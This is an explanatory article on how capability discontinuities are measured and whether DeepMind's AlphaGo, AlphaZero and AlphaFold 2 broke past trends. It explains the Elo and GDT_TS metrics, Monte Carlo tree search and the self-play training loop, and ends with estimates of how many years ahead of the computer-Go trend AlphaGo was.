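# AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 as sudden jumps in AI capability

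## What is a capability discontinuity, and how is one measured?

A sudden jump in AI capability is usually called a discontinuity, meaning progress on a metric that arrives well ahead of its past trend. AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 often come up in arguments over whether AI improves smoothly or in jumps. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, built the three programs between 2015 and 2020, and each did much better at its task than earlier programs.

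AlphaGo plays Go, the Chinese board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Decades of work had brought Go programs only to the level of human amateurs, according to DeepMind's project overview, *AlphaGo*. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional and the reigning European champion, by five games to none. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and then chief executive, announced the result three months later in *AlphaGo* (Hassabis, 2016), where he also reported that AlphaGo had lost one of 500 games in a tournament against the other leading programs. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that this milestone came a decade earlier than many people had predicted.

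AlphaZero followed in December 2017. DeepMind trained this single learning program separately on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, giving it only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported in *AlphaZero* that it won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, lost six and drew the rest. It also won 91.2% of its games against the champion shogi program, Elmo, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero, then the strongest Go player known.

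AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind entered it in CASP, a blind test of such predictions, in 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2's median error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

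These cases raise two questions. The first is what caused the jumps. A new algorithm, large amounts of computing power, plentiful data and patient engineering could each explain much of them, and each explanation gives different reasons to expect future jumps. The second is whether broad capability could jump in the same way, since playing Go and predicting protein shapes are both narrow tasks. Answering either question requires first defining a jump and deciding how to measure its size.

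### Counting the years

The most developed method comes from AI Impacts, a research project that studies how AI is likely to develop. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers kept extending until 2020, the size of a discontinuity is the number of years by which a result beat its expected date. Suppose the last record, five years ago, stood at 600 units, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. That is 200 units of progress, or 100 years' worth at the old rate. Five of those years really did pass, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In general:

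discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. It calls a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from a well-established trend, which is a matter of judgement. If the earlier data were sparse or erratic, a point far from the best-guess line is not very surprising.

The "past rate" is a crude measure. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines it as the average rate between two past data points, with no line of best fit. A researcher decides where the current trend began and whether to treat it as linear or exponential. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values. If the 600 units in the example had been growing by a third of one percent a year (initially the same two units), the jump to 800 would equal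 about 81 years of progress instead of 95.

Because the measure subtracts the elapsed years, a field that stands still for a century and then makes up all the missed progress in one step scores zero, however dramatic the step looked to the people who saw it. Beating expert predictions doesn't raise the score by itself either. AlphaGo's win may have come ten years before many people expected it, but they could have been misreading the trend.

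### Choices that change the answer

Whether an advance counts as a discontinuity depends most on the choice of metric. The first nuclear weapons were some 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosives when measured by energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts could not establish that they were progress at all in energy per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of a 140-character message. But the cable was so slow that a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, as *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) points out.

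Metrics that describe one feature of a product, such as a ship's size, had 4.6 discontinuities per trend, against 0.7 for all other metrics. This is some reason for caution about any jump in a single convenient number, because people can usually improve one feature a lot by giving up others. The German army did this in the First World War with the Paris Gun, which fired shells 25 miles up but was accurate enough only to hit a city.

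A metric can also have a built-in threshold. Aeroplanes steadily gained speed and range from 1903 onwards, but they could not set the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly the distance without stopping. That happened in 1919, with a crossing about four times faster than the best liner's, so sixteen years of gradual improvement showed up in the record all at once. Grace interprets the first intercontinental missiles similarly, and adds that anyone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump.

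The size of a discontinuity also depends on the shape of the curve used for the past trend. The SS *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. On an exponential trend, it was roughly 400 years early. But ship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, which climbs towards infinity at a finite date, and on that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere found the same sensitivity in records for travelling round the world. He puts Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit one year ahead of trend if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if it is measured by the logarithm of the time. The 1870 record was 740 years ahead by the first measure and 1,986 years ahead by the second.

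The spacing of the data also affects which discontinuities are found. The data on European book production are noisy and come at intervals of fifty or a hundred years. They yield four "large" discontinuities, but Grace gives little weight to any of them, including the one that follows the printing press. When points are a century apart, a deviation of a century from the trend line is ordinary noise. With dense data, the difficulty is deciding how soon to accept that a new trend has started. Land speed records show no jump of more than ten years when measured against one long straight line, but four when measured against several shorter lines.

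### How common are jumps?

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends contained at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, and 15 contained one of more than a hundred. Most of these were not robust. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the *Great Eastern*
- the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables
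- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun
- the first intercontinental missile
- a superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures

Neither of the two AI trends in the set, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years.

Grace also noticed that fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and that in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a discontinuity often starts a period of faster progress, so the years of progress gained in the jump itself are only part of its importance.

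It would be a mistake to conclude that about half of all technologies jump. AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It gathered around ninety suggestions from acquaintances, from questions posted online and from image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, and Discover magazine reported that it offered $50 to $500 for strong historical examples. Trends with a suspected jump therefore had a much better chance of getting in than trends without one, so the share found in the sample should sit above the share in technology at large. That makes it an upper bound, and a loose one. It fits equally well with a world in which jumps are fairly common and one in which they are very rare. (There is a small pull the other way: some trends cover only a short period, and may have had jumps outside it.)

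The LessWrong post *A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid this selection by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. It judged that 12 of them had a big discontinuity, and guessed that about four of those would prove large and robust on a closer look. That is 8%, compared with the 32% of trends in which AI Impacts found such a jump. The sample is fairer, but the judgements are much less reliable because they rest mostly on encyclopedia articles and one person's impression. One commenter objected that entries as broad as "robotics" contain many technologies, so they can easily include a jump even if jumps are rare.

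In another reply, a commenter objected to measuring discontinuities at all, arguing that almost anything looks continuous after enough archival digging, and that what matters is whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond. That seems right about consequences, since a smooth graph in a specialist journal does little to help a government surprised by a new weapon. But there is no obvious substitute for the trend when working out causes, because without it nobody can say how much there is to explain.

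### Elo ratings

For board games the usual metric is the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only differences between ratings mean anything. If one player is rated D points above another, the model predicts that player's average score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player with a 200-point Elo lead has an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76, which means winning roughly three games in four if there are no draws. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a straight rising line on an Elo graph represents exponential growth in those odds.

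Elo differences are hard to interpret when most games are draws or one side wins almost all of them. AlphaZero's 155 wins, six losses and 839 draws against Stockfish give it a score of 57.45%, or a lead of only about 52 points, even though it hardly ever lost. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, note that frequent draws at the top level compress the chess scale compared with shogi or Go. When results are lopsided, a single game can change the estimated lead substantially. If AlphaGo's opponents in its 500-game tournament are treated as a single player, its 499 wins imply a lead of about 1,080 points, but one more loss would have cut that to about 960. A large jump in Elo is therefore hard to measure precisely unless there are players of intermediate strength to compare against.

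### CASP and GDT_TS

Protein structure prediction has an unusually good benchmark in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. John Moult of the University of Maryland and colleagues started it in 1994 in response to several groups that had announced successes in the early 1990s that did not hold up in practice. Some of those groups seem to have "predicted" structures they already knew. CASP has run every two years since. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, and release only the sequences. Competitors typically have three weeks to submit models. Assessors compare the models with the experimental structures, knowing each team only by a number. The seventeenth round closed to predictions in September 2026 (CASP, 2026).

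The main score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes the calculation. A program lays the predicted backbone over the real one as closely as it can, then finds the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of its true position. The score is the average of the four percentages. A model with 60% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8 would score 83.75.

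Very roughly, a score of 20 means the model is largely random, and 50 means its overall fold is right. At 70 the model is accurate globally and locally, and above 95 it is as good as one built from experimental data. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4.

The score stops at 100, so a method already close to the top has little room to jump, whatever its merits. The proteins also change from one round to the next, so some of the change in scores between rounds comes from easier or harder targets. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that most of the targets are harder to predict than a randomly chosen, recently solved structure would be on average.

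### Computing power

All three systems rely on neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a computer feeds in an example, such as a Go position, compares the network's output with the desired one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network gives good answers for positions it wasn't trained on.

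Training compute is the total computation used to train a system. For a program that learns by playing against itself, this includes all of its practice games. Running compute is what the finished system uses to choose a move or make a prediction. The two can differ greatly. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, to generate AlphaZero's practice games and another 64 to train the network, but AlphaZero needed only four to play a match.

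This makes it awkward to hold hardware fixed. Sempere quotes a list of research projects in which AI Impacts named Go as a possible "discontinuity in Elo rating achievable, adjusted for hardware". The adjustment is sensible, since a bigger computer can raise a program's rating. But in the 1,000-game chess match, Stockfish ran on 44 ordinary processor cores, while AlphaZero had 44 cores and four TPUs, which Stockfish could not have used. Matching the two machines by price, electricity use or raw operations per second would give three different handicaps. None of these would account for the huge amount of compute used to train AlphaZero, whereas Stockfish was developed mostly through years of human effort.

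Commenters on *A prior for technological discontinuities* had the same difficulty with language models. One argued that when a lab gets better results by spending more along a known curve, any discontinuity is in the spending, and that budgets are easier to forecast than inventions. Another replied that several of the historical jumps in AI Impacts' collection had also come from sudden spending.

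## How did AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero work?

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, eighteen years before any program beat a professional at Go. Like most chess programs, it had two parts. A search function looked ahead through possible sequences of moves, and an evaluation function scored the position at the end of each one. Using a procedure called minimax, the program assumed that both players would always choose their best option and worked backwards from the scores to choose its next move. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

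Go has many more possible sequences of moves to search than chess. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives typical figures of 35 legal moves per turn in chess and 250 in Go, with games lasting about 80 and 150 moves. Looking four moves ahead therefore means examining about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

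Size alone can't explain why Go was harder for computers than chess, because chess is also far too big to search to the end. Chess programs can stop early and still estimate who is ahead, largely by counting the pieces. In their AlphaZero preprint, Silver and colleagues describe how the chess program Stockfish scored a position in 2017 by adding up material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and other features, each with a carefully tuned weight. A minimax program needs a usable score like this to work backwards from, but Go has no such formula. All the stones are alike, and a stone's worth depends on whether the group around it will survive, which may not become clear for another fifty moves.

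### Monte Carlo tree search

A program can judge a Go position by playing the game out to the end many times, with fast, partly random moves for both sides, and averaging the results. This works because the winner of a finished game is easy to determine by counting territory. These quick games are called playouts, or rollouts. Averaging them had already produced superhuman programs for backgammon and Scrabble, but only weak amateur play in Go.

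The big improvement came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the results of earlier playouts to decide where to look next. The program keeps a tree of positions it has examined, with a running average for each move, and repeats four steps:

1. Select: go down the tree from the current position, at each turn choosing a move that has done well so far or that the program has seldom tried.
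2. Expand: on reaching the edge of the tree, add a new position.
3. Evaluate: play the game out from there.
4. Back up: add the result to the average of every move along the path.

After thousands of repetitions, the program plays the move it has visited most. The tree grows deeper along promising lines than elsewhere. With unlimited time the method converges on perfect play, though no real computer comes close to that limit.

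Plaat, who had written minimax programs for his thesis, describes this as a shock to people in the field. They had learned to check every move, because a harmless-looking move can set up an attack many moves later, but the new method deliberately skipped moves and played Go much better. GnuGo, a program built on the best earlier methods, ranked at 5 kyu on KGS, a popular Go server, about the level of a middling club player. Crazy Stone and Zen, the strongest commercial programs to use tree search, reached 6 dan there, a strong amateur rank. They also narrowed the search by learning from records of human games which moves experts tend to play.

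According to Plaat, progress then stalled for some years. A playout is only as good as its moves, and moves chosen in microseconds are bad. Researchers knew that playouts often misjudged positions, and most tried to fix this by improving the playouts.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind kept the tree search and added two neural networks. A policy network proposed promising moves, so the search could ignore most of the 250 options. A value network estimated who was winning, so the search didn't have to rely entirely on playouts. Both were convolutional networks, which were developed for images and apply the same small pattern detectors at every point of the board. The training had three stages.

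AlphaGo first learned by imitating human players. DeepMind took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on the KGS Go server and trained a 13-layer policy network to predict the human player's next move. This took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). The input included the stones and some information computed from the rules, such as how many empty points adjoin each group and whether a capturing sequence called a ladder would work. On positions held back from training, the network predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other group at the time. Silver and colleagues found that small gains in this accuracy made the program much stronger.

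They also trained a much cruder policy for the playouts. It matched the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in two microseconds, about 1,500 times faster than the network, which took three milliseconds.

The second stage trained the network to win rather than to predict a good amateur's moves. It used self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. DeepMind made a copy of the policy network and had it play 1.28 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made every move by the winner slightly more probable and every move by the loser slightly less so. This reinforced the winner's bad moves too, but over enough games the better moves became more probable. After a day of training, the new network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it won 85% of games against Pachi,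 the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. Earlier networks trained only on human games had won 11%.

The third stage produced the value network. DeepMind first trained it on positions from the human games, each labelled with the game's eventual winner. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same label, so the network memorised whole games instead of learning to judge positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million new games by self-play and took a single position from each. With this training data, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. The finished network judged positions nearly as accurately as playouts by the self-play policy network, using 15,000 times less computation.

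During a game, AlphaGo ran the four steps of tree search with these parts slotted in. The policy network gave each legal move a prior probability, which steered the selection step. At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluated the new position in two ways and mixed the answers:

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

Here v is the value network's estimate, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), and z is the result of one fast playout. λ sets the balance between the two. DeepMind used λ = 0.5, which beat either method alone. If the network gave +0.4 and the playout ended in a loss, the position scored −0.3.

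The search used the policy network trained on human games, even though the self-play version was the stronger player. A search needs alternatives to compare, and DeepMind presumed that the human-trained network suited it better because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network had narrowed down to a single best one. The self-play network contributed to the match program only indirectly, by generating the games that trained the value network.

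AlphaGo ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs in its match against Fan Hui. Fan Hui also played AlphaGo in five informal games with much less time per move, and won two.

The version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, now usually called AlphaGo Lee, had larger networks and ran on 48 of Google's TPU chips. DeepMind also switched to training the value network on games that the full AlphaGo program, including its search, played quickly against itself, and repeated this cycle several times. Okun, who reported from AlphaGo's 2017 match against Ke Jie, writes that AlphaGo Lee searched 100,000 moves per second, compared with 100 million for Deep Blue.

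### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, dropped the human games. It started from a network with random parameters and learned only by playing itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017) list three further changes in *AlphaGo Zero*. The input was just the black and white stones, without the hand-designed features. One network replaced two, giving both move probabilities and a value. The search used no playouts and relied on the network's value alone.

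("Just the stones" includes the last eight board positions and whose turn it is. The rules of Go forbid repeating a position, so a single snapshot of the board isn't enough to tell which moves are legal.)

The search in AlphaGo Zero chooses moves by nearly the same rule as the original AlphaGo. At each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of Q + U, where

U = k × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + N)

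- Q is the average value of all the positions the search has reached through this move.
- P is the move's prior probability, which comes from the network.
- N is the number of times the search has already tried the move, and "total visits" adds up N over all the moves available in the position.
- k is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

Q favours moves that have worked out well. U favours moves that the network likes and the search has neglected, and it shrinks as the visits mount up. Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position with three candidate moves, and k is 1:

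| Move | P | Q | N | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.52 | 74 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 24 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

For move B, U is 0.30 × √100 ÷ 25, or 0.12. Move A has the best average and the highest prior, but the search tries B next because B's average is close to A's and the search has explored B less. Move C has the largest bonus, but the bonus doesn't make up for C's poor results so far.

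Suppose the next simulation goes through B and reaches a position that the network scores at −0.25. B's average drops to (24 × 0.50 − 0.25) ÷ 25 = 0.47, and its total drops to about 0.59. A's total of 0.60 is now higher, so the following simulation goes through A. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, which here would be A.

### How the network and the search improve each other

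In the example, the network initially gave the three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search divided its 100 visits 74, 24 and 2. The visit shares are usually a better guide than the initial probabilities because they take account of a hundred later positions that the network hadn't yet evaluated. AlphaGo Zero's training uses these shares as the target, adjusting the network so that its initial probabilities are closer to 74%, 24% and 2%. The next search from a similar position then starts from better probabilities, so it wastes fewer simulations on bad moves and explores good ones more deeply. This produces still better visit shares for the network to learn from.

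The network also learns to predict the result of the game from each position, which is labelled +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Better predictions make the Q values more accurate, which also improves the search.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, combine the two goals in a single loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

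l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

- z is the game's actual result for the player to move, +1 or −1.
- v is the network's predicted result.
- π (pi) is the list of search probabilities, one for each move. During training they are proportional to N^(1/τ), where τ is a "temperature". At τ = 1 they equal the visit shares, and as τ approaches 0 all the probability goes to the most visited move.
- p is the list of move probabilities from the network, and πᵀ log p means: multiply each search probability by the logarithm of the matching network probability, then add up the results.
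- θ (theta) stands for all the network's parameters, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares.
- c is a small constant, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero.

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If the network predicted 0.4 and the player won, this term contributes (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. The second term penalises disagreement with the search. For the three moves above, it comes to 0.71 with the original priors and would fall to 0.64, its minimum, if the network matched the search exactly. The last term discourages large parameters, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training games.

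When training starts, both outputs of the network are noise. The network can still learn because simulations near the end of a game can reach finished positions, which the rules score exactly. Presumably it first learns to evaluate endings, then positions from which it can predict an ending, and so on back towards the opening.

Self-play training is not guaranteed to keep improving a program. Earlier research had suggested that programs might cycle through the same strategies, or forget how to beat old ones while learning to beat new ones. To reduce these risks, DeepMind added random noise to the priors at the start of each search, so that any move might be tried. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picked moves with probability proportional to their visits instead of always playing the most-visited move, which made the games more varied. A new version of the network was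 used to generate games only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match against the current best. Silver and colleagues report that learning progressed smoothly, without oscillating.

### The two training runs

The first run lasted about three days. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, using 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Its network had 20 residual blocks, each a pair of convolutional layers with a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. At 72 hours, DeepMind matched it against the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the same time limits. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0, using four TPUs to its opponent's 48.

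The second run used a network of 40 blocks, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. AlphaGo Zero then played AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. Master had the same kind of network, search and self-play training as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-designed features and the playouts. AlphaGo Zero won by 89 games to 11.

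AlphaGo Zero learned Go in only partly the same order as people do. After three hours it was capturing stones greedily, like a beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. During training it also discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for variations that nobody had known. It took a long time to understand ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, although people learn them early. The original AlphaGo had been told whether a ladder would work as part of its input.

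To test how much the human games helped, DeepMind trained a network of the same design to imitate them. This network started out stronger, but the self-play program was beating it within the first day. The imitating network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, with 54.3% correct against 49.0% for the self-play network from the three-day run, but this did not make it the stronger player.

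Even the fully trained network depended heavily on search. The network from the 40-day run had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it chose moves directly, which was a little below the 2015 AlphaGo with search.

AlphaGo Zero learned without human knowledge of Go, except for the rules and the fact that the board looks the same when rotated or reflected. But DeepMind did use human knowledge of machine learning to build it, taking the network design from image recognition and tuning the search settings using a network from a preliminary run.

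### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which followed two months later, applied the same method to chess and shogi. Neither game suits it as well as Go does. A pattern of Go stones means much the same anywhere on the board, and convolutional networks are built on that assumption. Chess pawns move only forwards and can advance two squares on their first move, and a queen can cross the board in one turn. Chess games can also end in a draw.

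DeepMind changed several parts of AlphaGo Zero to make AlphaZero. AlphaZero predicts the expected result, counting a draw as 0, instead of the chance of winning. It does not use rotations and reflections of the board. DeepMind also dropped the 55% test, so one network updates continually and always generates the next games. The settings were the same for all three games, except that the amount of exploration noise depended on the typical number of legal moves in each game.

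AlphaZero still needed the rules of each game, a separate way of encoding its board and moves, and a separate network trained from scratch. In chess, the input records castling rights and repeated positions, and the output covers 4,672 conceivable moves, each described by the piece's starting square and the way it travels. In shogi, where players can put captured pieces back on the board, the output covers 11,259. When DeepMind used a plain list of moves instead, the results were almost identical, but training was slightly slower.

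| Game | Program to beat | Time to pass it | Full run | Training games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 9 hours | 44 million |
| Shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours | 12 hours | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 34 hours | 21 million |

These figures come from the December 2017 preprint, which measured strength at one second per move. Because 5,000 TPUs generated the games, four hours of training amounts to more than two years of work for a single chip. In Go, the finished AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. DeepMind did not try to repeat the much longer training of the 40-day version. When *Science* published the final paper a year later, VentureBeat reported that the Go training took 13 days and gave the same chess and shogi times as before.

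The result in chess surprised people partly because AlphaZero used Monte Carlo tree search, which had done badly in chess. For at least forty years the strongest programs had used alpha-beta search, an efficient form of minimax that skips lines it can prove irrelevant. Silver and colleagues suggest that a neural network might change this because its evaluations are usually good but sometimes badly wrong, and Monte Carlo tree search averages them. If the network overrates one position in a hundred by a full point, the average over all hundred rises by only 0.01. Minimax selects the line with the best evaluation, so it may well choose the overrated position. This would explain why earlier attempts to put neural networks into alpha-beta programs had disappointed, although the networks' slowness was also a handicap. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for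 Stockfish.

### What was new

| Version | Date | Human games | Playouts | Networks | Hardware in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | yes | yes | two | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | yes | yes | two | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | yes | yes | one | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | no | no | one | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | no | no | one per game | 4 TPUs |

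Most of the techniques were older than the programs. Tree search had been the standard method in Go programs for nine years when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, and the bonus U is a variant of a formula that C. D. Rosin published in 2011. Other groups had already trained convolutional networks to predict expert moves. Residual networks came from research on image recognition, and Tristan Cazenave was applying them to Go at about the same time as DeepMind.

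Self-play was even older, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program was learning that way by the 1960s. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used it to become superhuman at backgammon by the mid-1990s. Two Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, had also taught themselves, but reached only a weak amateur level. AlphaGo Zero's central method was to alternate between working out how good its current policy was and using the result to improve it. This is called policy iteration, and textbooks had covered it since 1960.

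DeepMind's main additions in 2016 were a value network that could judge Go positions well enough to be useful and the method of training it on one position per game. In 2017 the main addition was a closed loop in which the search trains the network that guides the search. Others had come close to this. In 2014 Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues trained a network for Atari video games to imitate the choices of a tree search, but the search never used the trained network, so the search could not improve. In 2017 Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber used a loop much like AlphaZero's to beat the best previous results in Hex, a simpler board game. Their paper appeared at a conference in the same week as the AlphaZero preprint, so somebody would probably have tried the idea on Go soon if DeepMind had not.

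## Did AlphaGo and AlphaZero break the trends in Go and chess?

When AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015, it was between four and twenty-one years ahead of the earlier trend in computer Go, depending mostly on which years are used to calculate that trend. AlphaZero was at most about a year ahead of the trend in chess.

### Go programs before AlphaGo

Go players start at a rank of around 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu, then move up through the amateur dan ranks, from 1 dan to about 7. Professionals use a separate dan scale that stops at 9. Between amateurs, a difference of one rank is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player has on the board when the game begins. Handicaps make it possible to compare a weak program with a strong person, and for much of the history of computer Go there was no better measure.

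Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. Fifteen years later, programs were still at about 20 kyu, the level of a novice. Until 2000, the Ing Cup, a computer tournament, offered its winner a further prize for beating strong young players, with more money for smaller handicaps. In 1997 the program Handtalk won one of these prizes by beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone start. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the handicap fell by a little under one stone a year, but unevenly. It went from 17 stones to 13 in one year, while another three years brought no progress.

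Grace combined these results with ratings from the KGS server and informed guesses about the early programs, and concluded that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. The early part of this record is weak. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go and supplied some of the guesses, warned that programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no real ratings. KGS ratings are more reliable, although owners could run their programs on any hardware and tended to use bigger machines for important events. One version of Zen gained close to one dan a year on KGS between 2009 and 2013.

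In 2011 another version of Zen, on a 26-core cluster, reached 5 dan on KGS, which is better than the vast majority of hobbyists. Programs also began to beat professionals with fairly small handicaps:

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | MogoTW | Catalin Taranu, 5 dan | 7 stones |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Ishida Yoshio, 9 dan | 4 stones |
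| March 2016 | Zen | Kobayashi Koichi, 9 dan | 3 stones |

Zen beat Kobayashi eight days after AlphaGo finished beating Lee Sedol without a handicap. In 2014 Crazy Stone played a serious match without a handicap against Franz-Josef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan, and won the first game but lost the match.

Progress on KGS had slowed by then, but picked up again shortly before DeepMind announced AlphaGo. One or two researchers at Facebook built Darkforest, a program based on a neural network. A version that also used tree search reached a solid 5 dan, two or three ranks higher than the program had been a few months earlier. Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because it had started using neural networks too. Others were already combining neural networks with tree search, as DeepMind was, with far fewer resources.

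### How many years ahead was AlphaGo?

For its 2016 paper, DeepMind ran a tournament between AlphaGo and the best existing Go programs, with about five seconds per move. Silver and colleagues anchored the rating scale to Fan Hui's professional rating of 2,908.

| Program | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | 1 CPU | 431 |
| Pachi | 16 CPUs | 1,298 |
| Zen | 8 CPUs | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1,929 |
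| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |

AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone was 961 points on one machine and 1,211 on the cluster used against Fan Hui. DeepMind used the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, so almost no time separates the two programs, and the discontinuity is the lead divided by the past yearly rate of improvement.

That rate must be converted to Elo points. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur dan on KGS with about 230 points, which gives the stronger player a 79% chance of winning. Grace's long-run pace of one rank a year is therefore about 230 points a year. But Zen was already ranked 5 dan in 2011, and the best programs in DeepMind's tournament four years later were ranked 6 dan. The trend over those four years is only a quarter of a dan a year, or about 58 points.

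| Past rate | AlphaGo on one machine | AlphaGo distributed |
|---|---|---|
| One dan a year | 4 years | 5 years |
| One dan in four years | 17 years | 21 years |

AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity is ten years, which falls between the values in the two rows. There is a reasonable case for either rate. Thirty years of data should count for more than four, though much of the longer record is guesswork. But many people in the field thought the pace had changed, which would justify starting a new trend.

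The slower rate is also very uncertain, because ranks are whole numbers. A program that goes from 5 dan to 6 dan may have gained anywhere from almost nothing to almost two ranks. If the true gain was close to two ranks, AlphaGo was only about 8 to 11 years ahead.

The Elo figures also contain errors. Crazy Stone ranked four dan above Pachi but was rated only 631 points higher, which makes a dan worth about 158 points instead of 230. With that conversion, every number in the table grows by nearly half. The handicap games suggest an error in the opposite direction. DeepMind rated Crazy Stone at 2,526 when it received four handicap stones. With a 364-point lead, AlphaGo should have won about 89% of those games, but it won 77%, so its rating may be somewhat too high compared with the other programs' ratings.

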